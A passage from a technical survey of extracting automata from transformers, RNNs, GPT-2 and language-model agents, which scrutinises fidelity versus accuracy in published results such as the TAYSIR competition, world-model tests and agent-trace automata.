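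Even an exact ISAN would lack most of what makes a DFA useful to a reader. Its vector can take infinitely many values, so a reader can't list the states or draw the transitions between them, and two prefixes rarely lead to the same vector. An ISAN can also be large even when its rank is low. At rank 4,000, the matrix for a single token would have 16 million entries, twice the number of parameters in TinyStories-8M.

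## Whether automata extracted from small transformers match the model

Most published experiments on transformers use small networks trained on artificial languages. In several, the extracted automaton looked right but either did not match the network or matched it for a trivial reason. Telling these cases apart requires two separate measurements.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of test strings on which the automaton gives the same answer as the target. Accuracy is the share on which the automaton gives the correct answer for the language the target was supposed to learn. Fidelity measures whether the extraction succeeded, while accuracy also depends on how well the target was trained.

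Suppose someone trains a transformer to accept binary strings with an odd number of 1s, but it ends up accepting every string. Half the binary strings of any given length have an odd number of 1s.

| Extracted automaton | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One state, accepts everything | 100% | 50% |
| Two states, accepts odd numbers of 1s | 50% | 100% |

If an extraction method returned the two-state DFA, a reader would conclude that the transformer had learned parity, when in fact it ignores its input.

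The automaton's agreement with the target and its accuracy on the language are easy to confuse because they are close whenever the target has learned the language well. If the target misclassifies 2% of strings and the automaton differs from the target on 1%, the automaton misclassifies between 1% and 3%.

The measured fidelity of an extracted automaton depends on the choice of test strings. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages with two kinds of test set. One contains random strings, and the other contains pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, with one string in the language and one outside it. RNNs and transformers generally did worse on the pairs, so a model can do well on random strings without having learned the rule. Similarly, an extracted automaton can match the model on random strings but differ from it on others.

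A fidelity figure also means little without the score of the best constant answer. If a network rejects 99% of the test strings, a one-state DFA that rejects everything has a fidelity of 99%.

Definitions of fidelity also vary. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as the sum of the differences between the network's outputs and the automaton's, which would make 0 the best score, but its tables report a fidelity of 100 for every language.

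### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition invited teams to extract simpler models from 21 trained networks. The organisers, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, report in *TAYSIR Competition* (2023) that they chose the 11 classifiers and 10 language models from more than 10,000 networks they had trained. More than 40 teams registered, but seven submitted a model.

Contestants received each network in full, along with its validation data but not its training data. The organisers ran the submitted models on a hidden test set. They compared the models' answers with the network's outputs, even when they knew the correct answers, so the competition measured fidelity to the network. Half of the score came from the error, a quarter from memory use and a quarter from running time, both relative to the network's. Memory was a poor measure of simplicity, because the software used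 about 120 megabytes even for an empty model.

Only two of the 21 networks were transformers. One was a single-layer classifier with vectors of 12 numbers. The other was an eight-layer language model with vectors of 256 numbers, trained on the same English verbs that Weiss and colleagues had used for an RNN in 2019.

The way the organisers selected networks made the transformer classifier easy to extract an automaton from. For each task, they looked for the transformer that needed the least computation while keeping its error below 2%. None of their transformers classified the protein data or the context-free languages better than chance, so they used only RNNs for those tasks. They also made the extraction tasks harder by leaving out networks that their own simple extraction methods could already handle.

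### Results on the classifiers

The two best teams used only the networks' outputs. The winners, Muškardin and colleagues, used L* and the tree algorithm with tests guided by the candidate automaton. They also used the validation strings as extra tests. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes the runners-up's method, a version of L* with Angluin's random tests. The error in the table is the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network disagreed.

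| Task | Network | States, winners | Error, winners | States, runners-up | Error, runners-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple RNN | 7,708 | 7.5% | 38,400 | 8.4% |
| 2 | simple RNN | 8 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| 3 | GRU | 9 | 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 4 | GRU | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| 5 | GRU | 5 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| 6 | LSTM | 18 | 0.002% | 2 | 0.001% |
| 7 | transformer | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| 8 | GRU | no structure found | 32.7% | 1 | 32.7% |
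| 9 | simple RNN | stopped after 200 rounds | 0.7% | 33,700 | 3.1% |
| 10 | GRU | stopped after 1,500 rounds | 1.5% | 18,300 | 5.2% |
| 11 | LSTM | stopped after 500 rounds | 0.8% | 16,000 | 2.2% |

Muškardin and colleagues report much lower errors for some tasks, such as 0.12% and 0.075% on task 1 for their DFAs with 200 and 7,708 states, but these numbers are fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. The organisers' results list the larger DFA's error as 0.07503, which is 7.5%, so the smaller DFA's error must have been about 12%.

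The larger DFA also agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation strings, despite being wrong on 7.5% of new strings, because the learner had tested the DFA on the validation strings and repaired it after each failure. The network's training language was regular, and no language in MLRegTest needs more than 613 states, so most of the 7,708 states must describe the network's own deviations from that language or the learner's incomplete approximation of them.

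An automaton can make no errors on a test set and still not be equivalent to the network. On task 2, the winners' eight-state DFA had zero test error, but stronger tests led them to a ten-state DFA. On task 6, the runners-up's two-state DFA made fewer errors than the winners' 18-state DFA. Stronger tests found many more counterexamples to the 18-state DFA, and it kept gaining states.

The transformer in task 7 shows the same problem more clearly. Both teams extracted a two-state DFA that agreed with it on every test string. But the training language rejects strings that contain certain blocks of four consecutive symbols, and a DFA needs more than two states to track how much of a block it has just read. The transformer's accuracy on the test set was 1.0, so the two-state DFA must also have classified every test string correctly, even though it can't implement the rule. The transformer may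 have learned the same two-state approximation, or it may have learned the full rule and the extraction failed to recover it.

The runners-up could easily have missed it with their queries. With 64 symbols, their L* needed only 129 membership queries, none longer than two symbols: the empty string, the 64 single symbols, and the 64 extensions of one of them. The equivalence query then used random strings of 22 symbols, and Angluin's formula requires 530 of them at the team's settings. A particular block of four symbols appears in about one in 880,000 such strings. A much better test would use pairs like those in MLRegTest, in which one string contains a forbidden block and the other is the same string with one symbol of the block changed.

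On task 8, the network classified proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes with 73% accuracy. The longer the runners-up ran their learner, the larger and less accurate its automata became, so they submitted a model that always answers "no". The winners' model agreed with the network on only one more string than that model did, in a test set of nearly 5,000. The network in task 11 was trained on the same data but was much easier to approximate, so the protein data alone do not explain the failure on task 8.

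Constant answers also had small errors on tasks 9 to 11. On task 9, two other submissions had errors of 7.258% and 92.742%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the other always "no". The network therefore probably gave the same answer to about 93% of the test strings. The winners' error of 0.7% is still much lower than that of a constant answer. On task 10, the best constant answer apparently had an error of 6.8%, and the runners-up reduced this only to 5.2%, using 18,300 states.

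Some of these networks may need a different kind of machine. The data for tasks 9 and 10 came from context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, and Muškardin and colleagues suspected that the network in task 1 also behaved like a context-free language. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract visibly pushdown grammars, a restricted kind of context-free grammar in which each symbol always opens a bracket, always closes one or always does neither. Their method replaces an equivalence check that used an RNN's internal state. It needs only yes-or-no answers, so it applies unchanged to transformers. They also noticed that the earlier method queried the network only on well-formed strings, so it could not detect how the network treats other strings. The new method estimates how far the target is from having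 any such grammar.

### Results on the language models

TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023) defines a language model's output as the probability of the whole string. Muškardin and colleagues grouped these probabilities to learn a Moore machine with one label per group. In their example, nine validation strings have outputs between 0.01 and 0.95, and the three groups have means of 0.015, 0.45 and 0.83. A new output of 0.3 is closest to 0.45, so it gets the middle label. After reading a string, the learned machine returns the mean for the label of its last state.

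Such a machine gives every string one of a few fixed values, so it isn't a language model. Unless the lowest value is zero, the values of all possible strings add up to infinity instead of 1. The machine also has no next-token probabilities, so it can't generate text directly.

The competition measured the mean squared difference between the two probabilities, which is a weak test when most strings are very improbable. On tasks 7 and 9, both leading teams had an error of zero, and the runners-up needed only five states for task 7. The networks in these tasks had learned SPiCe language 10, a biological data set. On an RNN trained on the same data, weighted L* had a word error rate of 65% even with nearly 5,000 states, so the five-state PDFA probably did no better at predicting symbols. Its mean squared error on the validation strings was below 10⁻³³, which suggests that the probabilities were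 so small that answering zero for every string would also have scored well.

For the transformer, the winners extracted a Moore machine with 1,412 states and 20 labels. Its squared error was 28% lower than that of the organisers' baseline, a WFA extracted with the spectral method. The runners-up extracted a PDFA with 218 states, which had an error 8% below the baseline and did not pass their random tests. None of these figures measures how often the automaton and the transformer agree on the most likely next letter. According to TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, the public archive includes several more transformers that the organisers trained but did not use, so other researchers could extend the comparison.

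### One-layer transformers on seven languages

Adriaensen and Maene tested transformers more systematically, but their method uses more than the model's outputs, because its equivalence query partitions the transformer's activations. They trained one-layer transformers to predict the state of the language's DFA at every position, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols for training and 1,000 strings of 100 symbols for testing. They trained three transformers with different random seeds for each of the seven languages, and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds.

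The languages all use the symbols 0 and 1. "Ones" contains the strings with no 0, and "First" contains those that begin with 1. In (01)* and "depth two", the symbols act as opening and closing brackets, nested at most one and two deep, respectively. The two grid languages describe someone who moves left or right along a row of two or three squares and stays in place when a wall blocks the move. Parity contains the strings with an odd number of 1s.

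| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Average length before they disagree | Target machine recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.650 | 0.650 | 59.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 0.950 | 0.950 | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| (01)* | 0.996 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
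| Depth two | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.458 | 0.496 | 17.9 | 2 of 3 |

Accuracy and agreement are averages over the last ten positions of the test strings. The maximum length is 101 because the transformer also makes a prediction before the first symbol.

The extraction recovered the target machine in 19 of 21 runs, and each of those 19 took at most 0.3 seconds. When all three runs return the target machine, its agreement with the transformer equals the transformer's accuracy, because the machine always gives the correct answer. The agreement column therefore provides evidence independent of accuracy only for First and Parity, where at least one run returned something else.

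Depth two scores perfectly on the last ten positions, although the first disagreement comes after 45 symbols on average. This is because almost every test string is in the dead state by position 90, so a network that always output "dead" would score 1.000. The average length before a disagreement is a better measure for languages with a dead state.

### Why the Parity machine came back

The Parity transformers did no better than chance at the end of long strings, and they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. There are theoretical reasons to expect transformers to have trouble with Parity. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct two-state machine, in 0.24 and 0.12 seconds. That machine computes Parity perfectly, but it agreed with the transformers only about half the time on long strings.

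The equivalence query accepted the machine because its breadth-first search extends only the first string to reach each cell of the partition. These first strings are short, and these transformers still count correctly on short strings. The search gets to long strings only if the strings it extends keep reaching new cells.

Comparing outputs alone would have exposed the mismatch at once. If the automaton and the transformer disagree on half of all 100-symbol strings, the chance that they agree on ten random strings of that length is only 1 in 1,024. Using long strings matters more here than testing exhaustively, because testing every string of up to 17 symbols takes 262,143 queries and might still find no disagreement.

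Finding the counterexamples does not produce a good automaton, though. In the third run, the extraction ran out of time and returned a large machine. The other two runs returned the target machine, so the whole difference between the averages of 0.458 and 0.496 comes from the third run. The large machine's rate of agreement with its transformer at the final positions was therefore about 11 percentage points higher than the two-state machine's would have been.

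Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. Their results support this, but finding the correct machine does not prove that the transformer has learned the language. It is evidence only that the transformer behaves correctly on strings about as long as those the check explored. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) makes the same distinction in its evaluation, counting agreement on every word of up to six symbols separately from equivalence on all words.

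### What happens without rejected strings

Language models normally learn only from examples of acceptable text. Adriaensen and Maene imitated this by training the same transformers only on strings in the language. Every prefix of such a string can be extended to an accepted string, so no training string reached the dead state.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Target machine recovered, as published |
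|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.417 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |
| Ones | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |
| Grid, two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 0.992 | 0.992 | 3 of 3 |
| (01)* | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 of 3 |
| Depth two | 0.000 | 0.621 | 0 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.471 | 0.517 | 2 of 3 |

The published count for (01)* must be a mistake. The target machine always gives the correct answer, so it would have agreed with these transformers at 0.000 of the positions, not 1.000. The total is therefore 8 recoveries out of 21, not 10. All eight come from the grids and Parity, which have no dead state.

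For First, Ones and (01)*, the extraction returned the target machine without its dead state. These machines accurately describe what the transformers had learned. They have high fidelity and low accuracy, the opposite of the Parity machine. The result for Ones is trivial, however, because its DFA has only one state once the dead state is removed, so the transformer had seen only one label and always gave the same answer.

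The missing state can go unnoticed under a common way of scoring character prediction, which counts a string as accepted only if the network predicted every symbol in it to be valid. After the first invalid symbol, nothing the network predicts can change the result, so a network can get a perfect score even if it processes the rest of the string as if the error had not happened. Adriaensen and Maene show that, with suitable labels, the machine for a grid of n squares gets a perfect score on brackets nested at most n − 1 deep, even though it has no dead state.

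### Extraction through a surrogate

Zhang and colleagues, who extracted their DFAs from a surrogate RNN instead of the transformer itself, report an agreement of 0.996 for Parity.

A transformer that has learned Parity almost perfectly could produce that figure, and the two-state DFA would describe it. So could a transformer that gives the same answer to 99.6% of the test strings, which a one-state DFA would describe equally well. The second possibility is worth considering because transformers usually fail to learn Parity, and a classifier that fails on a balanced data set can give a constant answer without losing accuracy. However, Adriaensen and Maene's Parity transformers failed without becoming constant, since they gave the right state for about the first 17 symbols.

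The transformer's own accuracy would help to separate the two cases, since it would be close to 100% in the first and 50% in the second on balanced data. Another option is to compute agreement separately for the strings the transformer accepts and those it rejects, and average the two. An automaton that gives the same answer for every string then scores 50%, however lopsided the transformer's answers are.

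Adriaensen and Maene's objection that the automaton describes the surrogate is weaker when testing the automaton than when searching for it. If one compares the automaton's answers directly with the transformer's, high agreement is evidence about the transformer's behaviour no matter how one found the automaton. During the search, however, L* can't find a string on which the transformer behaves unexpectedly but the surrogate RNN doesn't. And if the RNN differs from the transformer on 1% of strings and the automaton differs from the RNN on another 1%, the automaton may differ from the transformer on up to 2%.

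### Correct next tokens from the wrong states

A model can predict valid next tokens almost perfectly without distinguishing the states of the process that generates them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified game of Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the board predicts a valid next move in more than 99% of positions.

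The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test, because two states may differ only in what they allow several tokens later. Vafa and colleagues use two such tests. Both need only outputs from the model, but they also require the true DFA, so they check a given automaton instead of extracting one.

- The merging test takes two prefixes that lead to the same true state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one prefix and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. A single exception counts as a failure.
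- The separating test takes prefixes that lead to different states. It compares the shortest continuations that really separate the states with those that separate them according to the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the real ones that the model recognises.

These tests correspond to the two decisions L* makes about rows in its table. If a model fails the merging test, L* would split one true state into several. If it fails the separating test, L* may treat different true states as one.

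Vafa and colleagues trained transformers with 89 million to 1.5 billion parameters on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. These models are small compared with current language models but far larger than the others in these experiments. The map has 4,580 intersections, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the true DFA has about 21 million states. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks.

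| Training data | Valid next turns | Merging | Separating, precision | Separating, recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detour test randomly replaced a tenth of the model's turns with other valid turns and checked whether the model still reached the destination. Without detours, all three models found valid routes at least 96% of the time. With detours, the two trained on efficient routes performed poorly, as their low scores on the other tests would suggest.

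The merging test is strict. The model trained on random walks passed it every time with one-token continuations, but its score fell to 0.50 with longer ones. The test counts a token as allowed only if its probability is above a threshold, usually 0.01, so a token with a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure, much as under quantisation. A low merging score can therefore come from many small irregularities or from a badly wrong map. The random-walk model's performance with detours suggests that its errors often did little harm.

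Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each model's directions. This comes closest to extracting an automaton, although they fixed the intersections in advance and let the algorithm add only streets. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The map reconstructed from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes still contained many impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the model's map.

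A smaller experiment shows that a wrong state structure may have little effect on next-token accuracy. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes transformers trained to generate strings from three small DFAs. They reached 100% accuracy on two of them and at most 98.3% on the third, where the theory predicted failure. The gap was more obvious when the researchers tried to read the DFA's states from the hidden vectors, a test that uses more than the model's outputs.

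Training data can determine whether a transformer learns the right structure. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing Othello transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both predicted legal moves well, but the championship model scored 0.00 on the merging test, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 on it and at least 0.99 on both parts of the separating test. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic model 97%. An automaton with the states of the real game would therefore match the synthetic model closely and the championship model poorly.

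The same tests can work with text replies alone. Vafa and colleagues gave large language models statements about who sits where in a row of three seats and asked whether a further statement could also be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its merging score was only 0.21, and it recognised 56% of the statements that separate two states. The best merging score among the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, was 0.53.

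## Extraction from large language models and agents

Researchers have mostly extracted automata from networks that had an alphabet of a few dozen symbols and ran on the researchers' own computers. A commercial large language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, runs on a company's servers and usually returns only text. Researchers have dealt with these differences by restricting the model to a small task or by modelling an agent's actions instead of its tokens.

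### The size of one observation table

For an automaton with n states and k symbols, the observation table of L* has nk + 1 rows, because every stored prefix except ε is also an extension of another. Each row needs one query per suffix. The table below assumes a modest number of suffixes and 100 queries per second.

| States | Suffixes | Queries with 10 symbols | Queries with 50,000 symbols | Time with 50,000 symbols |
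|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 50,001 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 505 | 2.5 million | 7 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 10,010 | 50 million | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200,020 | 1 billion | 4 months |

These figures exclude equivalence queries and are based on one query per table cell, which is enough when the model returns probabilities. If the model returns only sampled text, estimating each probability takes about 1,060 queries, so the ten-state table needs 2.65 billion.

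With the probability threshold of 0.01 that Weiss and colleagues used, the ten-state table needs at most about 5,000 queries, but the learner then ignores at least 49,900 tokens after every prefix.

### One text, many token sequences

Extracting an automaton also requires choosing what counts as a symbol. The 2023 language model Llama 2 normally splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" also spell it. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 ways to split this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the paper's abstract.

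L* treats two token sequences that spell the same text as different prefixes, and the model's output may differ after each. An automaton over tokens can therefore be in two different states after the same text.

Using characters as symbols would give a much smaller alphabet, but a language model doesn't directly provide the probability of the next character. The exact probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens. Geh and colleagues proved that computing this sum is #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. A string of characters can also end in the middle of a token. If "Tokens" is usually split into "Tok" and "ens", a learner that extends "Tok" to "Toke" has stopped partway through "ens", so the tokens for "Toke" are not the beginning of the usual tokens for "Tokens".

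The usual shortcut counts only the split that the model's own tokeniser produces. In most cases Geh and colleagues examined, this split had nearly all the probability, but in one exception it had 0.04% and another split had 99.5%. The shortcut may be less safe for L* than for ordinary use, because L* queries many unusual strings. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites a finding that summing over splits improves a model's accuracy, especially on text unlike its training data.

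### What commercial interfaces hide

Research on membership inference, which tries to find out whether a text was in a model's training data, faces the same restrictions. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes typical commercial access as text only, without logits or the input's tokenization. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) likewise treats text-only access as more realistic than the logit access most earlier attacks assumed. With text-only access, weighted L* can't directly fill any cell of its observation table.

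Inconsistent answers do more damage when the alphabet is large. If a model answers yes-or-no queries with an error rate of only 0.1%, a table with 2.5 million cells will contain about 2,500 wrong answers. Each resulting false state adds 50,000 extensions to query, and some of those answers will also be wrong.

### Restricting the model to a small task

Carrasco and colleagues avoid the full vocabulary by combining the language model with a guiding automaton that specifies which symbols may come next. Each state of the guide has a mask that gives weight 1 to the permitted symbols and 0 to the rest. To get the next-symbol distribution after a prefix, they multiply the model's probabilities by the mask, optionally keep only the few most likely symbols, and rescale the result to sum to 1. The learner then extracts a PDFA from this combination. If the guide permits only the ten digits, each state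 has ten extensions to query instead of 50,000.

The resulting PDFA describes guided generation, which can give strings different probabilities than letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs. Suppose the only permitted strings are ab and cd. The model begins with a or c with probability 0.5 each, but it continues a with b only 1% of the time and c with d 99% of the time. Under the masks, b is the only permitted symbol after a, and d the only one after c, so ab and cd each have probability 0.5. If the model instead writes freely and only the valid strings are kept, ab makes up 1% of them.

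The guide's symbols can be words or phrases, which a tokeniser converts into one or more tokens. For GPT-2, the word "medicine" is a single token if a space precedes it, and otherwise becomes "med", "ic" and "ine". Carrasco and colleagues define a symbol's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This lets the learner use a small custom alphabet, though one symbol may require several steps of the model.

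### How Omit-Zero handles impossible strings

Masking gives many symbols a probability of zero, which causes two problems. One is that generation may never end. In an example with the symbols a and b, a string that begins with b has a 0.2 probability of ending at each later step. If the software keeps only the two most likely options, and these are a and b, it removes the end mark, and every string that begins with b goes on forever. Strings begin with b 70% of the time, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 0.3.

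The other problem is that a learner may waste work creating states for strings that can't occur, because the model still returns a distribution after a prefix that the mask rules out, and the learner compares these distributions. Carrasco and colleagues therefore changed the rule for when two prefixes are equivalent. Under their rule, two prefixes are equivalent if both are impossible, or if both are possible and have matching distributions after every continuation that is possible for both. Matching distributions must also permit the same symbols. In their example, two states have the same distribution and differ only in what follows b, which has probability zero in both. The new rule merges these states, which the older rule kept separate.

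Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, adapts the tree learner based on quantisation:

1. It begins with the empty string as the only state and stores the distribution after it.
2. For each state, it queries the extensions by symbols with positive probability and uses the tree to find the state each one leads to. All impossible symbols lead to a single "undefined" state, without any query.
3. It tests the resulting PDFA on random walks through the PDFA itself, so the test strings never include a symbol that the PDFA considers impossible.
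4. If a test fails, it finds the earliest point at which the two distributions don't match and uses it to add a state.

Carrasco and colleagues prove that, if the target is a PDFA, Omit-Zero stops and returns the smallest PDFA that is equivalent under the new rule. On random PDFAs with 1,000 states and ten symbols, many of which were impossible in any given state, Omit-Zero was about 24 times as fast as the tree learner without these changes. It was only about three times as fast as a version in which the target reported impossible strings, so part of the gain came from being able to recognise such strings at all. The proof and the speed tests rely on an exact comparison of two automata, which the random walks have to replace when the target is a large language model.

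### Which professions GPT-2 names

Carrasco and colleagues first used Omit-Zero to study bias. Their guide restricted GPT-2 to "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and then allowed ten fields, such as medicine, art and engineering. They kept only the two most likely symbols at each step and ran the extraction with two tokeniser settings.

| Prefix | With a space before each symbol | Without the space |
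|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The tokeniser setting changed the answer more than the choice between "man" and "woman" did. By Carrasco and colleagues' definition, the tokens for successive symbols are joined directly, so without the spaces GPT-2 would read "was trained inmedicine". The right-hand column therefore probably describes how GPT-2 continues a malformed sentence.

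The 0.57 and 0.65 in the left-hand column don't establish that GPT-2 associates medicine more with women, because the software rescales the two remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If medicine originally had a probability of 4% after both prefixes, engineering 3% after "man", and business 2.15% after "woman", rescaling would give the published figures for medicine. The difference between the sexes would then lie in engineering, which drops out of the top two for women.

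This comparison doesn't require an automaton, because it involves only two prefixes and one could read both distributions directly from GPT-2. An automaton is more useful when the guide allows loops, which make the number of possible strings unlimited.

### Sampling numbers from GPT-2 and from its automaton

The other case study does involve loops. Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 generate numbers between 0 and 1 under a guide that allowed only single digits. They extracted a PDFA in at most 30 seconds, using 100 quantisation intervals. Then they drew 10,000 numbers from each source and tested whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

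They repeated the experiment with a 300-second limit on extraction and a guide that permitted all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits.

| Test | Digits only | 994 numeric tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal ranges (chi-squared) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Twenty equal ranges (chi-squared) | 0.49 | extremely small |
| Whole distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.86 | extremely small |
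| Length of the number (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.99 | extremely small |

With digits only, no test found a difference. With numeric tokens, the PDFA matched GPT-2 on the first decimal place, the finest resolution that ten ranges can measure, but not at finer resolution. With samples this large, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a gap as small as 2.3 percentage points between the cumulative distributions at the 1% level. The tiny p-values therefore show that the PDFA's distribution differed from GPT-2's, but not that the difference was large.

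The quantisation intervals may explain the failure. Each is 0.01 wide, while the average probability of 994 tokens is about 0.001. Most tokens probably fall into the lowest interval whatever the prefix, so two distributions can favour very different tokens within that interval and still count as the same. With ten digits, the average probability is 0.1, and the same intervals are narrow enough. A real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would make the problem far worse.

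Carrasco and colleagues also generated numbers with Outlines, a widely used program for guided generation. On the ten-range test, comparing the Outlines numbers with GPT-2 gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻³³, so the PDFA was more faithful to GPT-2 on the first decimal place. Extracting the PDFA and drawing 10,000 numbers from it took 308 seconds in total, while Outlines took 400 seconds.

GPT-2 was released in 2019 and is very small by current standards. The method needs only next-token probabilities, so it would run unchanged on any current model with public weights.

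### Automata from the actions of agents

Recent work on modern models is mostly about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent's trace is a record of its actions and their results. Grouping similar actions shrinks the alphabet from tens of thousands of tokens to a few dozen kinds of action.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent for penetration testing, the search for security weaknesses with the owner's permission. The agent used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and made 20 attempts, of up to 20 steps each, to gain administrator rights on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The same model then turned the traces into symbols by proposing categories for the commands and for their results, merging categories with similar meanings, and assigning a pair of categories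 to every step.

The state-merging method ALERGIA then built one automaton per machine from the 20 sequences. Each automaton is a Markov chain whose states are labeled with the pair of categories. Two states can have the same label if the agent behaved differently after each, so the chain can represent some memory of earlier steps.

On one machine, an ordinary user could run any command as administrator. According to the chain, the agent exploited this immediately after discovering it in 30% of cases, and otherwise explored further before succeeding. Even if all 20 runs reached this state, 30% is only six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

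Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains could help two weaker language models on the same machines, with five attempts per machine. They did not measure how well the chains predict new runs.

| Help given | Successes in 60 runs, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes in 60 runs, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common path to success | 1 | 7 |
| Short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
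| Detailed written strategy | 5 | 13 |
| Suggestions at every step | 17 | 23 |

To give step-by-step suggestions, a program tracked the current state in the chain and proposed one action at a time. This worked best for both models, and the larger one succeeded on six of the 12 machines. But the program also discouraged repeated commands and detected dead ends, and no run used these aids without the chain. The chains came from successful attacks on the same machines, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help on new ones.

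The original chains can be hard to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success, and another from 41 to seven by dropping unlikely transitions and merging loops. One of the loops merged in the second chain included reading a particular file, which was important for success.

### Predicting failure from a trace

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used a simpler construction on twelve public data sets covering tasks such as repairing software, using websites and serving customers. They assigned each message in a trace to one of 6 to 42 activities, mostly by fixed rules such as taking the name of the tool the agent called. They arranged the traces in a tree and merged all nodes that ended in the same activity. They then dropped any transition that occurred only once, unless it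 was the only way to continue.

The two searches in the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute" become one state. Before the final step, the automaton therefore also accepts "user, search, execute", which never occurred, and traces that repeat "search, edit" any number of times.

The automata have between 7 and 43 states, one for each activity plus a start state. The construction always gives this number, so a small automaton doesn't mean that the agent's behaviour is simple. The current state is just the last activity, so the automaton is equivalent to a table of pairs of activities. Cho and colleagues confirm that its predictions agree with those of such a table to within 0.0009 bits per step.

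Longer memory improves the predictions. On five data sets, the automaton's average prediction error was 0.93 bits per step, compared with 2.44 bits for a model that ignores the order of activities. Letting the automaton also use up to seven earlier activities reduced its error to 0.73 bits. So the last activity doesn't fully determine the agents' states, whatever those are.

The automata replayed almost all of the new traces from the same data sets and rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps Cho and colleagues had shuffled. They detected between 61% and 98% of single-step deletions, depending on the data set.

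To predict whether a run would fail, Cho and colleagues replayed it through the automaton and recorded how often it visited each state, how long the messages were, how many errors occurred there and how surprising the transitions were. They then trained a classifier on these measurements. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.941 for telephone-company customer service, 0.903 for tasks on websites and 0.799 for SWE-agent, which repairs software. The share of a trace that the automaton could replay did not predict failure by itself.

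Much of this success doesn't depend on the automaton. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as length and activity counts scored 0.720. Using the same type of classifier, Cho and colleagues scored 0.813 with measurements from the automaton and 0.793 with measurements from the sequence alone.

They also built a monitor that flags runs likely to fail before they end. On SWE-agent, it fired after 32% of the run on average and had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, of 0.904. But 84.3% of these runs fail, so flagging every run gives a higher score of 0.914. Ranking the runs using only their first quarter scored 0.66, which is better than guessing but much less accurate than predicting from the full trace.

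### Recorded traces and chosen inputs

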